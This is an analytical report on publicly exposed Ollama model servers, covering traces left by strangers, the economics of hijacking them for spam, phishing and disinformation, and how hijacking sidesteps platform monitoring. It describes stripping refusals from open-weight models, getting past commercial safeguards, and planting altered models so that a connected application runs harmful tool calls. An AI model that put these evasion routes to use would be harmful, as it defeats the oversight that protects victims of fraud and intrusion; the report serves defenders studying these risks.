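|---|---|
| Markers such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys`, some including the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare internet address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus` together | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as `/etc/shadow` | 55 |

The rows add up to far more than 4,209 because many servers had several kinds of trace.

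These names match requests that decoys have recorded. GreyNoise saw requests to load a model from an address the sender chose. Vectoral's decoys received similar requests, along with about 40 attempts to create a model from a system file such as `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps its users' scrambled passwords. The names on Rapid7's 55 servers pointed to password files, Amazon cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key.

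Nobody knows whether those attempts worked. The method resembles a way of exploiting the flaw that Wiz found in 2024. Ollama's developers have since fixed that flaw, but Rapid7 couldn't tell which versions the servers were running. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, the survey was read-only and did not establish that anyone had exploited a server or stolen data.

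It is also unclear how many of the strangers were criminals. The most common traces are the most ambiguous, because a marker with the server's address in its name would be as useful for a researcher's survey as for a criminal's target list. GreyNoise thought researchers were probably behind the download requests it saw. There may also have been very few intruders, since one person with a script could mark thousands of servers. Even a well-meaning researcher who creates a model on someone else's server has changed that server without permission.

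The borrowed names are more suspicious. Cornelißen thinks they probably belong to renamed small models. An owner might rename a local model innocently, so that it works with a program that requests `gpt-4o` because it was written for OpenAI's service. It's harder to believe that 1,190 owners independently chose the same three names, one of which is for an Anthropic model. A reseller would have an obvious motive, since a customer who ordered GPT-4o would still get an answer, though from a much weaker model.

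This might also explain why some visitors to Vectoral's decoys asked for the "underlying base model name" and told the model not to repeat the alias they had supplied. They had probably come across renamed models before. Of all the traces Rapid7 found, these names come closest to evidence that someone was selling access to hijacked servers. But Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not check what was behind the names or whether anyone was using them.

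The 54.8% could understate the share of servers that strangers have visited, because someone who only sends prompts to an existing model adds nothing to the list, and an intruder can delete an entry afterwards. It could also be too high if the 7,675 servers include decoys, since a decoy that accepts every command would collect more markers than a real server. According to Ransomfeed, Rapid7 itself warned that counts of exposed servers should leave out likely decoys.

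Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers, or about 6,060, listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Using such a model through a signed-in owner's paid subscription would be much closer to the original form of LLMjacking than using the owner's graphics card, and more attractive to a reseller. But listing a cloud model doesn't show that the owner has signed in, and Rapid7 found no case of anyone successfully abusing a subscription.

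### Whether public scanners help attackers or defenders more

Censys helped warn about open Ollama servers, and Cohen and Fogel also name it as one of the tools that attackers use to find them. A search engine for exposed machines returns the same results to everyone who is allowed to search it.

Shodan and Censys mostly save attackers time and help them avoid notice. Attackers can choose targets without contacting the servers or running a scan that might prompt complaints to their hosting company. This could be enough to persuade someone with little skill to try. A group like the one behind the larger campaign GreyNoise reported needs the help much less, because it already runs large scans of its own. Without Shodan and Censys, such groups would probably still find most open servers, perhaps a few hours or days later.

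Defenders would lose more than attackers without internet scan data. Nearly every count of open Ollama servers comes from a company that scans the internet, and without Censys' data SentinelLABS would have had to build its own scanner or not study the question. A company can also look up its own addresses in the data to find a server that an employee set up and forgot. Insurers can check a customer's exposure from outside before they sell a policy, as Hinton points out.

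Censys also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for finding exposed machines. In an Axios exclusive, *Companies are building with AI*, Sabin (2026) reported a 63% rise in exposed AI infrastructure over nine months. Figures like this are good advertising for those tools. But Censys has been fairly careful with its numbers. It removed suspected decoys from its count of Ollama servers and, as Hinton notes, cautions that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

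The results help defenders only if somebody acts on them. Attackers search for open servers to use, but an owner who doesn't know that a server is open has no reason to look it up. Some of the markers that Rapid7 found in November had been there since June, although the servers' owners could have found them by checking the list of models on their own machines.

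## Producing spam, phishing and disinformation on hijacked models

A spammer who hijacks an open model server saves about $40 to $130 per million messages compared with paying for the same small model, which is a weak motive for a crime. Spam, phishing and disinformation, the three uses in the January warning, also all require things that a language model can't supply. By early December 2026, nobody had published a confirmed case of someone using a hijacked endpoint to write any of the three.

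### Spam and the price of text

A model can write spam in bulk, translate it and vary its wording. Varying the wording helps somewhat because filters flag identical text arriving in many inboxes. But the spammer still needs a list of addresses, mail servers that other providers will accept messages from, and something to sell. Filters also check a message's sender and links, which rewording doesn't change.

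SentinelLABS says hijackers work at "zero marginal cost", which is literally true because each additional message costs them nothing. How much this saves them depends on how much text the open servers could write and what the same text would cost to buy.

Suppose a server generates 20 tokens a second and each message is 300 tokens long, or a little over 200 words. Running all day, the server would produce 5,760 messages. At 87% uptime, the 5,000 capable hosts that SentinelLABS identified would together produce about 25 million messages a day, or 7.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, that output is worth about $750.

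The assumed speed is about right for a mixed group of machines. A computer must read nearly all of a model's weights from memory to produce each token, so its top speed is roughly the data it can read per second divided by the model's size. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) applies this rule to a 38-gigabyte model on an Apple computer that reads 400 gigabytes a second, and gets 10 to 11 tokens a second. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 5 gigabytes. The three NVIDIA server cards listed in *Bench360* (2025) read about 300, 600 and 933 gigabytes a second, so they could run such a model at up to 60, 120 and 187 tokens a second. A cheap rented server without a graphics card might read 50 gigabytes a second and produce 10 tokens a second.

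The assumed price is also close to what companies charge for Llama 3.1 8B, a model typical of those on open servers. Maxim AI's *llama-3.1-8b-instruct Cost Calculator* gives $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. In February 2026, LLM Stats' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* listed five other companies charging between $0.10 and $0.22. If the prompt is as long as the message, a million messages cost $39 at the lowest of these prices and $132 at the highest.

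The table applies those two prices to different guesses about how many servers a hijacker could use.

| Servers | Tokens per second, each | Messages a day | Price of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 that answered Censys in September 2025 | 20 | 8.6 million | $340–$1,140 |
| 5,000 capable hosts, 87% uptime | 20 | 25 million | $980–$3,300 |
| The same hosts, each with the slowest of the three cards | 60 | 75 million | $2,900–$9,900 |
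| All 16,059 open endpoints on one day | 20 | 92 million | $3,600–$12,200 |

The last row is an upper bound on the number of servers. It comes from *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study that scanned the internet for Ollama almost every day and found 16,059 endpoints on the final day, 13 February 2026. The first row is probably closest to what a hijacker could use on a given day, because most open servers don't answer a stranger's prompt.

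Processing prompts in batches could raise these totals. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), a study that ran its models through Ollama, mentions speed gains of two to five times from batching. Ollama handles one request per model at a time by default, so a hijacker would normally not get this gain. With a fivefold gain, the third row would reach 376 million messages a day, which would save $15,000 to $50,000, but only for someone who could deliver that many different messages a day.

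Hijacking also takes time, because the spammer has to find servers, weed out decoys and replace the machines that disappear. Half of the addresses that Xu and colleagues saw were active on five days or fewer. Someone who wants a million messages would probably spend more than $132 worth of time on this, and could instead run the same model on a gaming computer.

Larger models would be worth more to a thief. The blogger Simon Willison reports that Google doubled its prices for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon on 1 December 2026, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a million messages would cost $7,200. According to Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), thefts of this kind have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Those thieves used compromised cloud accounts, however, and most open Ollama servers hold nothing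 comparable.

Sysdig says self-hosted capacity is attractive because it is "unmetered and unattributed". Unmetered use saves a spammer very little money when generating short texts with small models. Any larger advantage from hijacking must come from the use being unattributed, meaning that no AI company has the spammer's name, payment details or prompts.

### Phishing

Phishing needs fewer messages than spam, so the saving is even smaller. At the same prices, 10,000 tailored emails would cost between $1 and $5 in total, even if the attacker gave the model 2,000 tokens of background on each recipient.

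The model can turn that background into a fluent message in the recipient's language, but someone has to collect the background first. Generating the text for free doesn't lower the attacker's other costs, which include setting up a believable sender and turning stolen passwords into money.

AI-written phishing can look convincing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied attacks built from people's public social media data. One group of participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and another rated real phishing samples collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The AI-written emails were rated more realistic and less suspicious.

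Factors other than AI may explain some of that difference. The AI-written emails were personalised, while most phishing that people report is mass-mailed, so the comparison partly measures the effect of personal detail. The group that read the AI-written emails also scored slightly lower on a test of phishing knowledge (0.51 against 0.58).

The AI-written emails tended to arouse less suspicion when they had higher ratings for personalisation (a correlation of −0.49) and for the sender's credibility (−0.44). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails, but in only two of the ten least suspicious. This counts against the idea that volume is the main attraction of a hijacked server. The most convincing messages require information about the recipient that a long list of addresses doesn't provide, and a criminal who has that information for a few hundred people needs hardly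 any computing power.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tests the effect of personal detail more directly. A model wrote messages using four increasing levels of information about a workplace, and participants said how convincing they found them. But the participants knew the messages were simulated phishing, and a "click" meant choosing a survey option to open the link. People expecting phishing may be warier than they would be at work, or more willing to click because nothing is at stake. The paper cautions that its results don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

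Neither study measured real clicks. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 9% to 20% of people fell for phishing in controlled simulations. Realism ratings don't show how much AI-written text would change that rate, let alone how much text from a compressed 8-billion-parameter model would.

A small model can probably write an adequate phishing email about a missed parcel or an expiring password, because such emails are a few sentences long and follow a familiar pattern. It is more likely to fail when it has to use a lot of background information accurately or keep up a long exchange with a suspicious victim. But criminals gain least from using a model for the simple emails, because a copied template works almost as well.

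### Disinformation and small models

A disinformation campaign can use a model to write articles, social media posts and biographies for invented journalists, in languages its operators don't speak. It still needs accounts that platforms don't remove, websites that look established and, above all, readers.

The evidence on writing quality is better for disinformation than for phishing, and it suggests that small models write well enough. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the leading models of the time barely outperformed models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing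 coherently and staying on topic, which small models have since become better at.

Conversation may be more dangerous than fixed messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants stated their opinions before and after discussing an issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group. With an extra technique, this rose to about 9 points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

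The technique behind that last result would be hard to use on an open server, though open servers often run models of this size. At every turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Open servers don't have that second model, so a hijacker would need a substitute for it, as well as at least 12 times as much text from the server. The figure for an ordinary hijacked copy of Llama 3.1 8B is therefore closer to 6 points than 9.

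Even 6 points is probably too high for a real campaign. The participants were paid to talk about politics and kept going for nine minutes on average, longer than someone scrolling through social media would spend on a stranger's post.

In these experiments, telling the model about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points, much less than the phishing ratings might suggest. Personal detail probably helps more in phishing because it makes the sender seem genuine, whereas the reader of a political argument still has to accept the argument. Models persuaded best when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. That inaccuracy would be a serious defect in most products, but people running a disinformation campaign can tolerate it.

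However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a study in which a model with 7 billion parameters was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasively it wrote when told to. Small models may therefore need more supervision, even if their best output is nearly as persuasive. The best-documented campaign to use a small model roughly fits this pattern.

### CopyCop ran its own servers

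CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future, a company that tracks such operations, counted more than 300 sites that the network set up in roughly the first eight months of 2025. The sites posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers, and the network began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future believes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

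CopyCop's text very likely came from small open-weight models on servers the network controlled. Dougan has spoken of using an uncensored version of Llama, and a script visible on his screen during a French television interview had a function called `restart_ollama()`. The US Treasury and *The Washington Post* have reported that the GRU paid for the servers.

Recorded Future narrows the model down to two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B, but this part is closer to a guess. It relies on the popularity of those versions and on a generated article that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future acknowledges that cutoff dates in a model's own output are often wrong.

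The article appeared on a fake American news site in February 2025 with the model's reply to its operator, about rewriting the supplied text, still included. Another published article contained a model-generated request for more context because the source text was unclear. Nobody seems to have read the articles before they went online. Recorded Future thinks that removing the model's refusals may have damaged its ability to follow instructions, but a small model could make the same mistakes with its refusals intact.

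CopyCop did not need to hijack anything to produce enough text. At an earlier stage it published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. If each article took 1,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, a month's output would cost between $2.50 and $8.40 at the prices used above, about as much as registering one website name for a year. A single server writing 20 tokens a second could write the month's articles in 11 days.

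So the GRU is very unlikely to have paid for servers to save money on tokens. It more likely wanted control over the model. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against the Russian view and called for models trained from a Russian perspective. Someone with their own server can alter the model, run it every day and keep the prompts private. A hijacked server is worse for all three purposes, because its owner can switch it off at any time and it may be a decoy that records everything.

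Automating its writing also did little to win CopyCop an audience. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that the network's new AI-generated content had received "little to no amplification" on social media. Of 35 American-themed sites it examined in 2025, only six had carried the network's original stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

Recorded Future nevertheless considers CopyCop's influence significant compared with that of other Russian networks. Its successful stories tended to be fake interviews, deepfakes and invented scandals, which pro-Russian influencers spread to their followers. The mass-produced articles mostly served to make the websites look like real news outlets. That may have made them worth having, but a rival network that could generate text for free and had no influencers would lack the means by which CopyCop's successful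 stories spread.

CopyCop therefore supports only part of the January warning. The state-backed campaign used a small, uncensored model, probably through Ollama, to write disinformation where no AI company could see it, but it ran the model on its own servers rather than hijacked ones.

### What strangers asked the decoys to write

If criminals were regularly using open endpoints for spam or phishing, some of their prompts should reach decoy servers. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers from 29 June to 20 September 2026, which received 56,063 requests to run a model. The researchers sorted the prompts by type, and none of their categories is for spam, phishing or disinformation.

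Most of the prompts were tests. About 31,700 were arithmetic problems, and others were requests for the model to repeat a phrase, spell a word backwards or identify itself. About 2,000 were general knowledge questions or creative writing tasks, and 19 were "toxic" requests, such as one for a methamphetamine recipe.

A phishing prompt could have ended up in one of the broader categories, but there can't have been many different ones, because the decoys' main text-generation function received only 173 different prompts apart from the sums and the reversed words. Someone writing tailored emails would have sent far more different prompts than that, although a spammer could send the same prompt thousands of times and rely on the model to vary the text.

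The researchers recorded 501 attempts by visitors to download models whose weights had been altered to remove refusals. These attempts alone don't show criminal intent, and few visitors followed up with a harmful request.

The closest thing to a scam was a set of 27 requests in which visitors tried to create models with instructions to demand a Bitcoin donation for having found a flaw in the system. The demand would have reached whoever used the altered model, most likely the server's owner, rather than an outside victim. The attackers had written the text themselves and wanted the model only to deliver it.

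These decoys had no real model behind them, which limits what they could have caught. Some could do simple sums and repeat phrases, so they would have passed an easy test. But a careful criminal would have noticed the canned answers to anything harder and left without revealing what they wanted the model for.

The April 2026 decoy that Kaspersky describes was more convincing, with 500 saved answers from a real model, and some visitors gave it tasks. One wanted help with the technical documentation for a microprocessor, and another wanted an erotic novel. Others asked it to organise social media posts about newly discovered software flaws. Kaspersky gives these only as examples, so they don't rule out phishing among the 175 hijacking attempts in the experiment's final week.

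Criminals have used open endpoints for other purposes. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who ran hacking tools on them, and *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. A lack of investigation therefore does not fully explain the absence of spam and phishing cases.

The lack of confirmed cases is fairly weak evidence that none exist. A phishing email doesn't show which computer its text was generated on, and Ollama's default settings don't give the server's owner a record of the prompts. A recipient, a mail provider and the owner could each have evidence of the same crime without being able to connect it. The first confirmed case is more likely to come from a decoy running a real model, or from police who seize a criminal's computer and find the list of servers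 on it, than from any of these three.

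## How hijacking avoids the safeguards of AI platforms

A criminal who hijacks a stranger's Ollama server avoids the people and software that an AI company uses to monitor its customers, but the refusals trained into the model remain. The January warning mentioned both kinds of protection, which work differently and fail for different reasons.

A laboratory trains its model to refuse some requests, such as one for a fake message from a bank. This behaviour is part of the weights, so an unaltered copy of Llama refuses the same requests on a gaming computer, a rented server or a hijacked one.

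A company that runs a model as a service can check and ban accounts, filter prompts and answers, and keep records for its investigators to search. SentinelLABS points out that these safeguards largely don't exist for released weights. The owner of a self-hosted server could add some of them, starting with a login, but owners of open endpoints haven't done so.

### What OpenAI could see in October 2026

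OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one from Russia and the other from Iran.

The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record) that the organisation's local staff apparently thought they were doing honest research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

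NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports, though, that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors. In one case they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI looked into the campaigns' impact and found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

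The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles, prepare pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

Hardly any of this investigation would be possible on a hijacked Ollama server. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators had to hide their location with VPNs. An open endpoint accepts requests from any country. OpenAI could also tie prompts to accounts, see that they were mostly in Russian or Persian, and group accounts that worked on the same campaign. Ollama has no accounts for its local models, and the server's owner normally has no record of the prompts. Even an owner who kept logs would see only the requests sent to that one machine, and would have to recognise a Russian memo about Peruvian schools as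 part of a covert campaign.

OpenAI closed the accounts and, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), shared information on both cases with the authorities. The owner of an open server could only close the port, and the operators would move on to another. The owner would have little to give the police beyond an internet address, which might belong to a VPN.

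Investigators could still work from the public side of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert community with copied academic work on its website. Anyone can examine such posts and websites, and Recorded Future learned a great deal about CopyCop that way. But outsiders would not have had the internal reports in which the Russian operators set out their aims.

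Platform safeguards can also be slow. The earliest article that OpenAI linked to the Iranian group appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before the ban was announced, although the group may not have used ChatGPT from the start. Both groups used VPNs to get past the restrictions on their countries. They also chose a closely watched commercial service when they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free, so quality or convenience probably mattered more to them than secrecy. But OpenAI can only catch people who use its models, so its reports cannot show how many other groups chose open-weight models instead.

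### How people remove refusals

A model picks up most of its knowledge and writing ability early in training, from huge amounts of text. The laboratory later adjusts the model to refuse certain requests. Someone who has the weights can undo much of that adjustment by training the model further or by altering its internal workings directly. The altered model sometimes performs worse than the original.

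Most criminals don't need to remove a model's safety training themselves. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that copies without it circulate on the same public sites as the originals. The article describes a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism. The two models that had lost their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Falcon3, an open-weight model with its refusals intact, was among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude. An open-weight model can therefore refuse such requests when it is released, but other people can then change how much it refuses.

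*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of how well refusals survive tampering. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. They sent the models harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. To ensure the tampered models were still useful, they counted only versions that had lost no more than 10% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one kind of tampering.

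When the researchers removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters became very compliant, but its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model like that might comply with any request but give little useful help.

The 21 models were less varied than University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), a notice of 25 August, suggests by calling them some of the most popular available. The main test covered models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and several were versions of the same model. Five were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. One of those defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any tampering.

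Small models are the right ones to test for open Ollama servers, because most of these servers run models of roughly that size. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and could tamper with them just as easily. They did not test the largest open-weight models.

Researchers also found that training a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals. An owner who fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore make it less guarded without knowing it.

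University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* lists mass disinformation and sophisticated email scams among the possible consequences. The test doesn't show how much removing refusals would help with either. A fake delivery notice reads much like a real one, so a request for one often gives a model little reason to refuse. Some models also refuse very little even when unaltered. Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter chat model had a harmfulness score of 0.64. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports that Cisco's researchers could manipulate leading open-weight models from several companies.

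A hijacker who wants a model without refusals can look for one of the few hundred hosts that already advertise an uncensored prompt, or try to download an altered model onto the server, as visitors to the decoys did. But removing refusals and downloading an altered model are just as easy on the hijacker's own computer.

### The other ways to get a model

A criminal who wants a language model can choose between several sources, and a hijacked endpoint is rarely the best on any single count.

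| Source | Cost | Model quality | Who could identify the user | Risk of being cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked endpoint | Time spent finding and replacing servers | Mostly small, compressed models | The owner or whoever runs the decoy, from an internet address and perhaps the prompts | High for each server, low across many |
| Open-weight model on own computer | Hardware and electricity | Whatever fits on the hardware | Police who seize the computer | Almost none |
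| Open-weight model on rented server | Rent | Up to the largest open-weight models | The hosting company, from payment and connection records | Moderate, depending on the host |
| Stolen cloud account | The work of stealing it, or about $60 a month from a reseller | The best commercial models | The reseller, and the AI company if it looks past the victim's name | High once the victim sees the bill |
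| Deceived commercial model | A subscription, plus the effort of getting past the safeguards | The best commercial models | The AI company, from the account and the prompts | High once the company notices |

Criminals who hijack models compete mainly with those who steal accounts. In November 2026, Google Cloud described the thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had dealt with during the year. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day in some incidents, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they revoked the access.

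The intruders usually got in with a stolen cloud credential. In several cases, they switched on the cloud provider's AI models, which the victim had never used, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. One intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

Other criminals then sell the access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a service called Jet Night, which offers supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google's researchers believe Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Someone who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million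 in costs.

If those calls accounted for the whole bill, they cost about $2 each. At the $20 per million output tokens that Google now charges for its leading models, $2 buys 100,000 tokens, enough for more than 300 spam messages. The bill may have built up over a longer period, since Sugue mentions the calls and the million dollars separately. Even at a tenth of that cost, though, the price of each call would have covered about 30 messages. Long automated jobs, in which a model reads large amounts of text and works through many steps, would explain the cost better than emails written one at a time. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, warns of "cheap, autonomous attacks", which would fit this pattern.

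A stolen account avoids fewer safeguards than an open endpoint does. The model can still refuse harmful requests, the AI company's filters still run, and the company can still examine how the account is used, although the account is in the victim's name. The theft is also hard to hide, and Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the intrusions and revoked their keys. The owner of an Ollama server gets no bill for a hijacker's tokens, so hijacking can go unnoticed for much longer, though the servers often disappear for other reasons.

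Google's researchers mention exposed endpoints as a target for these thieves, but the incidents in the press accounts centre on stolen credentials and cloud accounts. Jet Night's price also limits what a hijacked Ollama server is worth, because few people who can get leading commercial models for $60 a month would pay much for a small model.

The remaining option is to open an ordinary account and get the model to help despite its safeguards. FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding a reliable way around the safeguards would cost from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. These figures are for help with chemical, biological and hacking attacks, and text for spam or phishing is probably easier to get. Whatever the criminal asks for, the company still has the account and the prompts, as it did in the case of the Russian and Iranian operators.

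### If anyone can run the same models at home

The strongest objection to the January warning is that criminals can avoid platform safeguards just as well by running the same models at home. *Guardrails Under Test* says that a stripped model on private hardware comes with "no account, no logging, no content filtering" and no provider that can withdraw access.

The objection is right about secrecy, and could be stronger. A criminal who uses a hijacked server sends every prompt to a machine that a stranger controls, normally over an unencrypted connection, and that machine may be a decoy. A model at home can run without an internet connection, and nobody else sees the prompts unless the police take the computer.

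Defenders of the warning can reply that a hijacked host gives the criminal extra capacity and breaks the link between the user and the model. Text from small models is so cheap that the extra capacity matters mainly to people who also want to avoid opening an account and paying under any name.

Breaking the link helps a criminal only if the link would otherwise exist. CopyCop had its own servers and would have gained little from hijacking others. A fraudster who writes a few hundred tailored emails can generate them on a laptop. A spammer with a gaming computer is in much the same position, and investigators are more likely to trace them through the mail servers and payments than through the text.

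Hijacking has a greater advantage for criminals who don't own a computer suitable for running a model. They would otherwise have to rent one or open an account with an AI company, and either would create records that the police could request. With a hijacked server, they need no contract or payment. They would still need a VPN or another hacked machine to hide their internet address, and a decoy server would still record what they asked.

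Criminals who expect a raid also have some reason to use someone else's model, because it can keep records of their AI chats off their own servers. This works only if the program that sends the prompts doesn't save its own copy. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found AI chats, along with stolen credentials, on seven exposed servers linked to ransomware gangs.

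Hijacking probably most benefits criminals who use a model to run hacking tools for hours at a time. They need many more tokens than a fraudster does, their prompts name the systems they are attacking, and an AI company that noticed could ban them partway through an attack. They also need a fairly capable model, which rules out most open servers, but a few suitable servers may be enough. If they can also use software the owner has connected to the model, the attack may appear to come from the owner's address.

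## From using the model to controlling the computer

A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can use its models, but Ollama has no function for running other programs on the computer or browsing its files. To do either, an attacker also needs a flaw in the software or another program that the owner has connected to the model. Reuters wrote that criminals can "commandeer" these machines, which suggests more control than access to the models alone provides.

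Strangers can also add and copy models on an open server, as Cornelißen notes, so they could fill the disk or tamper with a model the owner relies on. This gives them roughly an administrator's access to one program, which is far less than control of the whole computer.

### What the "tools" label describes

SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. It concluded that nearly half the hosts are configured to execute code, use APIs and interact with other systems, but Ollama's documentation doesn't support that conclusion.

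The label comes from a list of capabilities that an Ollama server returns when someone asks about a model. Ollama's *Show model details* defines it as a "list of supported features" and gives the example of Gemma 4, which supports completion, thinking and vision. The server returns a separate list for each model, and the reply does not describe other software on the machine.

Ollama gives a model the "tools" label based on its template, the pattern Ollama uses to arrange the system prompt, the user's message and other parts into the text the model reads. According to Ollama's *Template*, adding a placeholder for tools to this pattern adds tool support. One publisher reported on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that without the placeholder Ollama rejected every request that included tools, even though the model could handle them.

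An owner can therefore get the label just by downloading a popular model. Ollama's *Tool support* (2024) lists Llama 3.1 among the first models with tool calling when Ollama introduced the feature in July 2024, and Llama was the most common family in the scan. The 48% is probably close to the share of hosts that had at least one fairly recent model.

SentinelLABS also found the exact combination of "completion" and "tools" on 38% of hosts, and concluded that these systems were "wired to interface with external software". That combination, however, describes any model that can write text and request tools but has no other abilities, such as reading images.

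An application can run commands that any model writes as ordinary text, without using Ollama's tool format, so more than 48% of hosts could have connected software. SentinelLABS has good reason to rate connected tools as the most severe risk, but it didn't measure how many hosts have them.

### The same request with and without an application

Suppose a stranger asks a bare Ollama server to list the files in the owner's home folder. The request must describe a tool for listing files, because in Ollama the sender supplies the list of tools. The model replies with a structured request to run that tool on the home folder, and the server returns this reply to the stranger. If the stranger's program runs the tool, it lists the files on the stranger's own computer.

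Ollama's *Tool calling* shows the same sequence with a question about the weather. The sender asks for the temperature in New York and describes a function called `get_temperature`. The model outputs a call to that function, the sender sends the result, 22°C, in a second request, and the model uses it in its answer. The server never runs the function and cannot check the temperature.

Now suppose the owner is a shop that has built a customer service assistant on the same server. When a customer types a question into a web page, the shop's application sends it to the model with descriptions of two tools, one for looking up orders and one for opening product manuals. The model returns a request to open a manual. This time the shop's application sent the question, so the tool runs on the shop's computer with the application's permissions, and the customer sees an answer based on the result.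 If the manual tool will open any file on the computer, a customer who asks for a password file might get it.

The danger arises when the application carries out the model's request. Spring AI's *ChatModel Tool Calling*, part of the manual for a toolkit for building such applications, warns that the toolkit's basic model interface doesn't run tools and that running them is "the caller's responsibility". The application's developer decides what the tools can access and whether a person must approve each use. A stranger who connects directly to port 11434 bypasses the application and so can't use its tools.

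Strangers could still cause harm indirectly, because they can create and copy models on an open server. One could put an altered model under the name that the shop's application uses. The altered model could then request harmful actions, and the application might carry them out. Some visitors to the decoys run by Elzer and colleagues did try to plant instructions in models, but to demand Bitcoin rather than to misuse tools. The damage would depend on the tools, since a function that only looks up orders can't be made to run commands. This is probably the most realistic way for an open endpoint to lead to something worse than unauthorized use of the model without a software flaw.

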